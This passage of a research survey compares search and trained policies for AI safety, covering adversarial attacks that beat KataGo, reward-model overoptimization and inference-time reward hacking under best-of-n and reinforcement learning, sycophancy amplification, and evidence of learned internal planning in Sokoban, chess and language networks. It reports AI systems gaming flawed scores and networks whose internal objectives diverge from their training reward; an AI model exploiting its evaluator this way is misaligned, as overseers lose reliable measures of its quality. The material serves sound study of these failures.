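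Wang and colleagues then blocked the passing trick and trained a second attacker, which lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and captures it. KataGo often predicts a win with over 99 percent confidence until one move before the capture. The attacker won every game against the network without search and 97.3 percent of games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than any human. The attacker still won 82 percent at one million visits and 72 percent at ten million, where a move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Search probably helps because it can find the capture before it happens, but KataGo evaluates the positions at the end of each line with the same network that misjudges rings.

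KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with such rings. After several months of this training, the network, playing without search, won 94.1 percent of 2,000 games against the original attacker, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Against this attacker, a small change in the training data therefore helped more than ten million visits of search did.

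New attackers soon beat this defense. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried a more thorough one. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained or retrained against each version, including figures from *Beyond the Board* for the December 2023 network.

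| KataGo version | Attacker's win rate with less search | Attacker's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any defense | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023, trained longer | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds against attackers | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |

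More search lowered the attacker's win rate in every row of the table, but it did not make KataGo safe. A different attacker won 42 percent of games against the last version at 65,536 visits, and another won 56 percent against KataGo's May 2024 network with the same amount of search. Most of the reliable attacks were variants of the ring trick that people can easily counter. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a different type of network, and it lost 78 percent of games to a retrained attacker at 65,536 visits, so KataGo's type of network was not the cause. They found that defending against any single fixed attack took little compute, but the defense did not extend to slightly different attacks.

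### What survives of the argument

Millidge was right that the training data give developers a strong means of control. Placing coins randomly in 2 percent of levels, or including ring positions in 0.08 percent of games, changed behavior that further training without them had not. This control weakens on inputs far from the training data, and the KataGo attacks show that a position can look familiar to a person and still be far from the data for a network.

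The evidence does not show that policies are generally safer than planners. A chess engine that searched coped better with shuffled pieces than a network of similar strength, and search protected KataGo against tricks. In the Wall tests, however, longer search made planners worse because they exploited errors in their world model.

Systems that search can also stay near tested behavior. A quantilizer does so by design, and so does a robot that uses its world model only to choose among eight actions proposed by a policy. After long reinforcement learning on a flawed reward, a policy that never searches may be further from anything people have checked than either of these systems.

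## Search and reinforcement learning against the same imperfect reward

The chess and Go programs compared so far differ in more than whether they search. A cleaner test gives search and training the same starting model and the same flawed score, then judges the results by a better score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, reports a controlled comparison of this kind. It used best-of-n as the search method and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, as the training method. Both started from a language model that had learned to follow instructions from human demonstrations.

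### A reward model in place of people

Judging heavily optimized answers takes many expensive human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized answers against each proxy and used the gold model to measure the answers' true quality. Gold scores are scaled so that the starting model averages 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

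With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One prompt asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. So the gold model is imperfect too, and the experiment doesn't measure the gap between its scores and what people want.

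### The two fitted laws

To measure how far each method had moved the model, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$ to the optimized policy $\pi$. It is the average, over the optimized policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, the KL follows from $n$ alone if no two answers tie. Let $u$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-n makes that answer $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely, because any of the $n$ samples could be the winner and the other $n-1$ must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives

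$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ this is $6.91 - 1.00$, or about 5.9 nats, and for $n = 60{,}000$ it is about 10.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL, these formulas fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how much optimization helps, and $\beta$ how much the proxy's errors take back as $d$ grows. Each method has its own values, which also depend on the proxy. Setting the derivatives to zero shows where the curves peak:

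- Best-of-n: $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a gold score of $\alpha^2/4\beta$.
- Reinforcement learning: $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d = 0$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a gold score of $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

The gain from best-of-n peaks and then falls to zero at twice the peak's $d$, which is four times its KL. The gain from reinforcement learning falls to zero at $e$ times the peak's $d$, or about 7.4 times its KL.

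If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.0 with about 150 samples. It is still 0.95 with 1,000 samples and 0.66 with 60,000, and it falls back to the starting model's level only at about 24 million. A developer who uses somewhat too many samples therefore loses little gold score on average.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right for very small $d$, because its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero.

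Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their scores stayed useful under more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Independent, normally distributed errors shrink the gains from selection but don't reverse them, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length in answers that are already too long.

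### Which method spoils the answers more

Per unit of KL, best-of-n both improved and degraded the answers faster than reinforcement learning did. But Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods. The KL of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the policy from the previous one, and the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Training can also change a policy in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without affecting either score.

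The proxy score is a fairer basis for comparison, since both methods optimize it. At equal proxy scores, the two looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but its gold score then peaked somewhat higher. In this experiment, search was at most slightly worse than a trained policy that had optimized the same score to the same degree.

The methods differ more in how much KL they can reach in practice. Reaching 20 nats by best-of-n would take about 1.3 billion samples per answer, whereas developers can reach a high KL with reinforcement learning by continuing to train. In this setup, penalizing KL during training worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL.

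A policy can also over-optimize without a separate evaluator. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on people's comparisons without first building a reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this method and related ones degrade similarly at high KL divergence.

### When the two methods give the same answers

Mathematicians can solve the problem of maximizing a reward under a KL limit exactly. The solution multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by an exponential of its score $r(y)$:

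$$\pi_\lambda(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}$$

where a looser limit allows a larger $\lambda$. Best-of-n multiplies the probability by $n u^{n-1}$, which also rises steeply with the score. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that for long answers the two become equivalent when $n = e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the KL limit. They also proved that any method which respects the limit and comes close to the highest possible reward must produce nearly the same distribution of answers as the exact solution. Two efficient optimizers of the same score therefore make nearly the same mistakes.

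That equivalence proof assumes that the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) independently of the others, and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended it to models in which each token depends on the recent ones. They also found that the two methods match exactly for a single-token output if the score $r$ is $\frac{n-1}{\lambda}\log u$ plus a constant, because $e^{\lambda r}$ is then proportional to $u^{n-1}$, the weight that best-of-n applies.

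For other scores the match is approximate. In an example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), best-of-n falls clearly short of the optimal trade-off between reward and KL until $n$ reaches about 50. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer approximation, which draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL is at most 0.007 nats higher than the exact solution's at the same average proxy reward.

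Search and reinforcement learning can also amplify the same kinds of bad behavior, such as sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its users whether or not they are right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that best-of-n and KL-limited optimization both amplify sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among those with the highest rewards.

These theorems describe an ideal KL-limited optimizer, and PPO is not one. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but it can produce worse results in reinforcement learning than a less accurate reward model. Best-of-n can return only answers that the starting model has produced. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, its chance of finding a rare trick depends on the trick's probability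 and the number of draws. If one answer in a million fools the evaluator, best-of-1,000 finds such an answer about 0.1 percent of the time, and that chance does not increase on later prompts. If reinforcement learning comes across the trick, it can make the trick common.

### Too many samples

Researchers now call the fall in quality under best-of-n "inference-time reward hacking" because it happens while a trained model is running. Khalaf and colleagues define it by a threshold beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. They prove that, for best-of-n, the true reward either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once.

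Suppose that the proxy ranks answers perfectly except that the top 5 percent by its score are worthless. Let the true value of every other answer be $u$, the share of answers it outscores. The average value of the answer that best-of-n selects is then

$$\int_0^{0.95} u \cdot n u^{n-1}\, du = \frac{n}{n+1}\, 0.95^{\,n+1}$$

This is 0.45 for a single answer, peaks at 0.62 with four samples, and falls to 0.32 with twenty and below 0.01 with a hundred. An evaluator that judges 95 percent of answers correctly can therefore be useless for a search over a hundred answers.

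HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best setting, requires true scores for a sample of answers. They tested it on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with a proxy that ran opposite to the true reward on the top 5 percent. Choosing a sample at random, with a tuned preference for higher proxy scores, gave a true reward about 10 percent higher than plain best-of-n when there were about 50 or more samples.

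Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a more general limit. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on the starting model's ordinary answers. If all of that error falls on one answer in $n$, the error there can be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, and best-of-n would draw such an answer about 63 percent of the time. The worst-case loss therefore grows with $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. On a scale from 0 to 1 with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ is 0.1 for 100 samples and 1 for 10,000.

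### Pessimistic scoring

One remedy is to distrust high scores for unusual answers. Huang and colleagues set a threshold from the sampled scores, reject every answer below it, and accept each remaining answer with a probability that rises with its score. This limits how much likelier any answer can become, much as a quantilizer does, and the limit doesn't loosen as $n$ grows. With 8,192 samples and a weak reward model, best-of-n lowered a small language model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by 5.6 percent, while their method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest reward model they tried, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and their method by 12.4 percent, so the protection didn't help there. Many of the differences were not statistically significant.

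Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty from the reward model's score. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The penalty is the size of the network's prediction error, which is larger for unusual answers. The table gives the percent accuracy of the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the best number of samples and at 512 samples.

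| Problem set | Reward model: best / at 512 | Reward model with penalty: best / at 512 | Penalty alone: best / at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 82.6 / 81.1 | 81.3 / 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 / 8.5 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 13.6 / 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mostly other reasoning) | 17.3 / 1.7 | 18.5 / 11.0 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

In one case the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On the two harder sets, the penalty did better alone than with the reward model, so the reward model was steering the choice toward wrong answers. Yu and colleagues trained the penalty only on GSM8K, which makes its success elsewhere more impressive.

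Novelty scores like this one failed to identify bad plans in the Wall and Cube tests. The search method may explain the difference, since the cross-entropy method refines its plans over many rounds, while best-of-n only picks from independent samples. A stronger search could probably also find bad answers that get a high reward and a low penalty.

Plain best-of-n remains competitive if developers can tune $n$. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one. They prove that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal by this measure, but that it still leads to reward hacking when $n$ is too large. Tuning requires checking true quality, which is hardest where the reward model is least reliable.

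### From answers to actions

In the experiments on language models, the system produces one answer and receives one score. It has no world model and makes no long-term plans, so a bad choice results in only one bad answer. These experiments therefore measure how strongly each method exploits a flawed score, but not how dangerous a system would be if it pursued the wrong goal over many steps.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-n on simulated robots, sampling up to 75 candidate movements from a robot policy. A simulator with deliberate errors predicted only the next five control steps, and the system scored each prediction for progress and safety. Search with the flawed simulator helped on average. Over 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 percent. The share was 49.8 percent when the simulator had no errors.

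Using more candidates made results worse in some groups of tasks. In the hardest group involving human safety, where the simulated arm responded too strongly to commands, safe completion fell from 82 percent with 30 candidates to 70 percent with 75, and safety violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group because the effect was strong there.

Another test added a rule that allows only movements the simulator predicts to be safe. When the simulator had the wrong positions for objects, the number of unsafe movements that got past this rule rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. The simulator had predicted that all of these movements were safe, so no filter that relies on the same predictions could have caught them.

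## Whether trained networks learn to search internally

Training could produce a policy that searches internally even though nobody programmed or intended it to, a possibility that the comparisons so far have left out. Developers who avoided planners for safety would then have one anyway, with an objective that they did not write and might not be able to identify. Researchers have debated since 2019 how likely this is, and some have since examined the internals of trained networks to check.

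### Why training might build a search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, give two main reasons to expect internal search. One is that search copes well with variety. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits in total, and the network will face $N$ kinds of situation that each need different behavior. Training could spend everything on ready-made responses, which gives each situation $P/N$ bits. It could also spend $f(p)$ bits on building a search that contributes $p$ bits in any situation, and the rest on responses. Each situation then gets

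$$\frac{P - f(p)}{N} + p$$

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model, with assumptions they call questionable, to show why training on varied situations could favor search. In the model, training has $P$ bits of optimization power. It puts $p$ of them into a search process that provides $f(p)$ bits in every situation, and divides the rest among rules for $N$ kinds of situation. Each situation then gets $(P-p)/N + f(p)$ bits. As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not. For example, let $P$ be 1,000 and $f(p)$ be $\sqrt{p}$. With two kinds of situation, the best amount of search adds only half a bit to the 500 that each would get without it. With 40 kinds, each situation gets 35 bits instead of 25, and 20 of the 35 come from search.

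The other reason is that a search can be a compact way to store complicated behavior. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a short program that solves any maze. Training that favors simple solutions might therefore produce a general maze solver even if the network trained on only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues thought a network able to play chess well by itself would plausibly have to do something like a tree search inside.

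The main argument against internal search is that it takes too much computation. If running time is unlimited, the shortest program for a task is often a brute-force search. But a neural network has a fixed number of layers and operations, and any search inside it uses computation that could have gone into better ready-made responses. Tree search also needs many sequential steps, because it chooses what to examine next based on what it has already found, and a network with 15 layers can perform only a few.

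Hubinger and colleagues accept much of this. They expect that any pressure for speed would favor heuristics worked out during training. They also note that training changes a network in small increments, so it may never produce a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place. They think networks that carry information from one time step to the next are more likely to learn search, because they can spread it over several time steps.

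### The Sokoban network

The best-understood example is a network of that kind that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the network by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels with four boxes each, closely following a 2019 design. It has only 1.29 million parameters and no built-in world model or planner. The reward was 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, minus 0.1 per step.

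The network has three layers, which it runs three times before every move. Each layer has a memory of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that 59 of the 96 channels hold planned paths. For example, a high number on a square of a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square at different times.

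The 2025 analysis also explains how the network builds a path. The work is done by kernels, small grids of weights that the network applies at every square:

1. Start: some kernels detect boxes and targets and mark the first few squares of possible paths next to them.
2. Extend: other kernels lengthen each path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so paths tend to turn only when they have to.
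3. Stop: walls and targets produce negative numbers that keep a path from running through them.
4. Backtrack: the kernels that extend paths also carry negative numbers back along a path that has hit a wall, which weakens it and lets another path grow.
5. Compete: where two directions conflict on a square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one soon wins.

In one large level, a path growing backward from a target came to a junction and went straight on. It hit a wall, turned right and hit another. Negative numbers then spread from the second wall back to the junction, and the path took the other branch and met the path growing from the box. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

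Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same main features. In the main network, the competition between directions appeared within the first 1 percent of training.

### Changing the plan changes the behavior

A pattern that predicts later moves might not influence them, so several experiments changed the plan directly. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels at each step cut the share of levels solved by 58 percent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41 percent, compared with 11 percent for the 37 non-path channels. In another test, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels for box and agent movement to make the agent choose a different next move, and this worked in 88 percent of cases.

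*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment that changed an agent's whole route by editing the activations of a similar network. In 200 levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and in another 200 it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, it took the short route. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the planned direction for each square from the network's activations. They then added the probes' direction patterns to the activations to mark the short route as unused and to start the agent or box along the long one. The table gives the share of levels the agent then solved by the long route, alongside a control that used random patterns.

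| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe / random | Box's route: probe / random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% / 34% | 56% / 32% |
| 2 | 90% / 30% | 73% / 31% |
| 3 | 99% / 28% | 81% / 4% |

The results varied widely between random patterns, so the smallest difference, for box routes in layer 1, is weak evidence. The other differences are hard to explain unless the network acts on its plan.

The plan also improves with time. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) report that giving the network six extra steps of computation before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7 percent. On levels that it solved only with this extra time, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have the extra time.

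The network had also learned a way to get extra time. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. They also trained new versions of the network with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, and these replaced many of their circles with waiting. The circles therefore seem to give the network time to plan, though a few may be accidents.

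### Whether the Sokoban network searches

The two papers on this network reach different conclusions. The 2024 paper defines search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted results and choosing the one with the highest value. It concludes, with low confidence, that the network does not search. Probing did not reveal a value for each plan, and the number of positions a standard search algorithm needed for a level did not predict how much the network benefited from extra time. The 2025 paper examined the kernels and found competing paths and part of a world model. It calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for options that score high on an internal objective.

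The 2025 evidence is better because it explains how alternatives arise and how the network drops them. It is less clear what the network uses as a score. The strength of a path acts as a rough value, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network picks the stronger path. But this value does not match the training reward, which penalizes every step. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one route of 7 squares and another of 13. When they started the network with both routes drawn to within two squares of the target, it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network normally takes short routes because they connect first, and it has no measure of length.

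This is a small, harmless case of what Hubinger and colleagues feared, a trained system whose internal preferences differ from the reward it was trained on. The two match in ordinary levels, so success rates alone would not have revealed the difference.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The other detailed evidence comes from the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, playing without its tree search. It has 109 million parameters and 15 layers. Its training data came from tree searches by an earlier version, so it had a planner to learn from. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested it on 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not.

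In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. To find out where the network stores the information it uses to choose a move, Jenner and colleagues slightly altered each position, for instance by removing one piece, so that the best move changed. They ran the network on both versions and copied its activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If this made the network much less likely to play the right move, that square held important information.

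In the middle layers, the square that mattered most was the one where the player's next piece would land, such as h4 in the example. Altering it in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Altering the most influential of 61 other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Two further results support the same conclusion. A simple probe predicted the square of the player's next move from the activations with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from that square back to the square of the present move. Setting just one of its numbers, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

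This shows look-ahead, meaning that the network's choice depends on moves it has not yet played. Search also requires comparing lines of play, and the experiments did not test whether the network does this. In an essay with the same title as the paper, Jenner points out that a network could follow one promising line and fall back on a safe move if the line looked bad. A commenter doubted that the network looks ahead at all, and suggested that it might recognize the combination as one pattern, having learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file.

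*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether a network compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good. Altering the square that mattered later in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. This is some evidence of comparison, since a network that followed only one line would not behave this way. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the trace of the seventh was faint.

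Cruz found that the network used different components depending on which squares the pieces moved to and on whether the line ended in checkmate. The component that carries information backward responded to the same arrangement of captures whether that arrangement came early or late in the line. Cruz could not tell whether the network was planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

### When look-ahead finds the move and the network plays another

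A planner plays the move that its search rates best, but Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela's network often does not. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The network still showed the signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, though somewhat more weakly.

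Most of the lost solutions gave up a piece, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The last layers favored safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved.

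The failure probably comes from a habit that works in ordinary games and carries over to positions where it is wrong. The training objective does not explain it, because the tree search that supplies the network's training targets would have put 93 percent of its weight on the right move in these positions. Shard theory would predict something similar, since look-ahead here is one of several influences on the decision, and a cautious habit can outweigh it.

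In a safety evaluation, finding a search inside a network does not establish how the network will behave, because the network may not act on the result. A network can also compute a solution that never shows up in its behavior, and a modest change to its activations can bring that solution out.

### Planning inside language models

The evidence on language models is thinner. These models write one token at a time, but some sentences require the writer to know the end before the beginning. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its activations represented words that could end that line, such as "rabbit" and "habit" to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted the representation of an unrelated word,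 it wrote a line leading up to that word.

The model therefore chooses a destination and writes toward it, and it can hold more than one candidate. The experiment did not show that it drafts whole lines internally, predicts how they would turn out and compares them. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) note that such explanations also apply only to the prompts studied, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input.

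Other results are also partial. Earlier work found that a language model's activations partly reveal tokens it has not yet written, but Jenner and colleagues point out that this work did not focus on whether the information affects the next token. Some studies have found that language models do arithmetic using a collection of heuristics rather than a general method. The conflict between calculation and habit seems to occur in language models too. Sandmann and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which a model's middle layers contained the correct answer, but its tendency to agree with the user overrode that answer in the late layers.

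### Whether any network has an explicit, general-purpose search

The disagreement is partly about what "search" means. Some AI safety researchers use the word for any process that considers several candidates and keeps the best. Others mean a general method that can take almost any objective and return a good plan for it. The Sokoban network is a modest example of search in the first sense, and the chess network may be one in some positions. Researchers have not found search in the second sense in any of the networks studied.

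The Sokoban network's objective of getting boxes onto targets appears to be spread over the kernels that start paths at targets, the kernels that extend those paths, and the competition between paths. The 2025 paper calls the resulting path strengths an objective, but the network has no separate score that could be applied to another kind of plan. The steering experiments changed the agent's route to its goal, but none changed the goal. Jenner's essay similarly holds that any search in Leela's network would probably be specific to chess and could work without representing the aim of winning. Jenner gives this as a reason to consider the result only mildly useful for AI safety, because the usual worries concern a search with a compact objective.

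The Sokoban algorithm generalizes within its own game. After the researchers replaced the network's final part, which works only on 10 by 10 boards, it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. It failed on a simple 16 by 16 zigzag maze even with unlimited computing time, because a path's strength fades as the path gets longer. Multiplying some of the weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25. A general search method would not be limited in this way by the distance between a box and its target.

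These results partly support both of the original arguments. Training on varied puzzles did produce a reusable procedure in a small network, as Hubinger and colleagues predicted, and that network could spread its computation over many steps. But the procedure is specialized to fit the available compute, as the argument from limited compute would suggest. It extends a few paths in parallel through squares that a box can reach, so it can find few of the strange high-scoring plans that make wide search dangerous.

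It is uncertain how far these findings carry over to larger systems. The Sokoban network has about 1 percent as many parameters as Leela's, and researchers still could not interpret 21 of its channels or explain how it decides when to switch between boxes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* found signs of planning in a second type of network and a second game, but leaves open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Nobody has analyzed a large language model in comparable detail, so the evidence does not rule out a more general search in those models.

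## Proposals to retarget an agent's search

If a network did contain a general search process, people might be able to use it to control the network. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed doing this in three steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept of the target people want it to pursue, such as what its user intends.
2. Find its internal search process.
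3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

Wentworth calls the strategy "Just Retarget the Search". It requires much better tools than researchers now have for working out what happens inside a network. Many other safety proposals also assume good tools, and Wentworth argued that such tools would make most of the proposals' complications unnecessary.

### What the proposal assumes and what it would solve

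AI safety researchers often split the problem of giving an AI the right goal into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a good target, and inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue it. A mesa-optimizer whose objective differs from the one its designers trained it on is a failure of inner alignment. Retargeting would remove that problem, because people would set the internal objective directly, but it would not help them choose the target.

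The first assumption is that the network has a concept close enough to the one people have in mind. Wentworth expects this because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the structure of the world leads very different minds to the same concepts. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly research update, gives the example of a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules quickly wipe out detailed information about their motion. After a short time, a human, an alien or a superintelligence could do no better than predict the gas's behavior from its energy, volume and number of molecules.

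The second assumption is that training produces a retargetable search, meaning one whose goal people can replace while the rest keeps working. Wentworth relies on the arguments of Hubinger and colleagues, who expected varied tasks and a preference for compact solutions to favor internal search. Either assumption could fail, but Wentworth replied that a failure would also undermine many rival proposals, and that a system without such a search might not be very dangerous.

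Rohin Shah, who had earlier questioned Turner's account of agents that steer by their values, thought the rival proposals would work better with imperfect interpretability tools. One such proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. A debater that could read only a few of its opponent's neurons might still point out that the opponent seems to be thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting can't use such partial knowledge because it requires finding both the target concept and the search process.

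### Whether heuristics survive a change of goal

Shah also doubted that the systems people worry about will contain a retargetable search, mainly because search takes so much computation. A network that can perform $10^{15}$ operations cannot consider $10^{100}$ plans. It might consider ten plans, or a million, and choose the best, but then the result depends mostly on which plans it proposes. Changing how it scores them would not change the proposals.

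Retargeting works much better on a system that searches widely. Suppose training has made a network good at proposing plans for one goal, and one in a million of its proposals would serve the goal that people want to substitute. If the network compares ten proposals, the chance that at least one is suitable is about 0.001 percent. If it compares a million, the chance is 63 percent.

A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* used Stockfish to make a related objection. Someone could change the goal of Stockfish's search from winning to something about its number of pawns. But the search is fast because of specialized heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win, and these would be useless for the new goal, as would its endgame tables, which store the results of positions with few pieces. The commenter expected good heuristics to make a system many times faster,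 and compared a proper sorting method with shuffling a list until it happens to be in order. For ten items, shuffling takes about 3.6 million tries on average, while a good method needs a few dozen comparisons.

Wentworth answered that a general search can produce its own heuristics. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, a 2022 follow-up, defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that achieves it. Such a process can work from constraints instead of generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones. For example, someone planning a grocery trip starts with the tightest constraint, such as a free slot in their calendar, then picks a store near where they will be at that time.

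The best-understood way to produce heuristics is to ignore some of a problem's constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. A*, a standard method for finding routes, can use a heuristic of this kind in a maze. It explores first the squares with the lowest value of

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s, \text{goal})$$

where $g(s)$ is the number of steps already taken to reach square $s$ and $h$ is an estimate of the steps remaining. If the program ignores the walls, the straight-line distance to the goal provides that estimate. Of two squares that each took six steps to reach, one eight steps from the exit scores 14 and one three steps away scores 9, so the program explores from the second. If someone moves the exit, the program recalculates the distances and works as before.

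Wentworth argues that heuristics generally depend on the environment more than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with almost any road trip, and finding a time slot first helps a person with little free time plan a meeting, a workout or a film. The chess engine Stockfish's evaluation of a position is different because it is an estimate $h(s)$ for one fixed goal, winning, and changing the goal means learning a new estimate.

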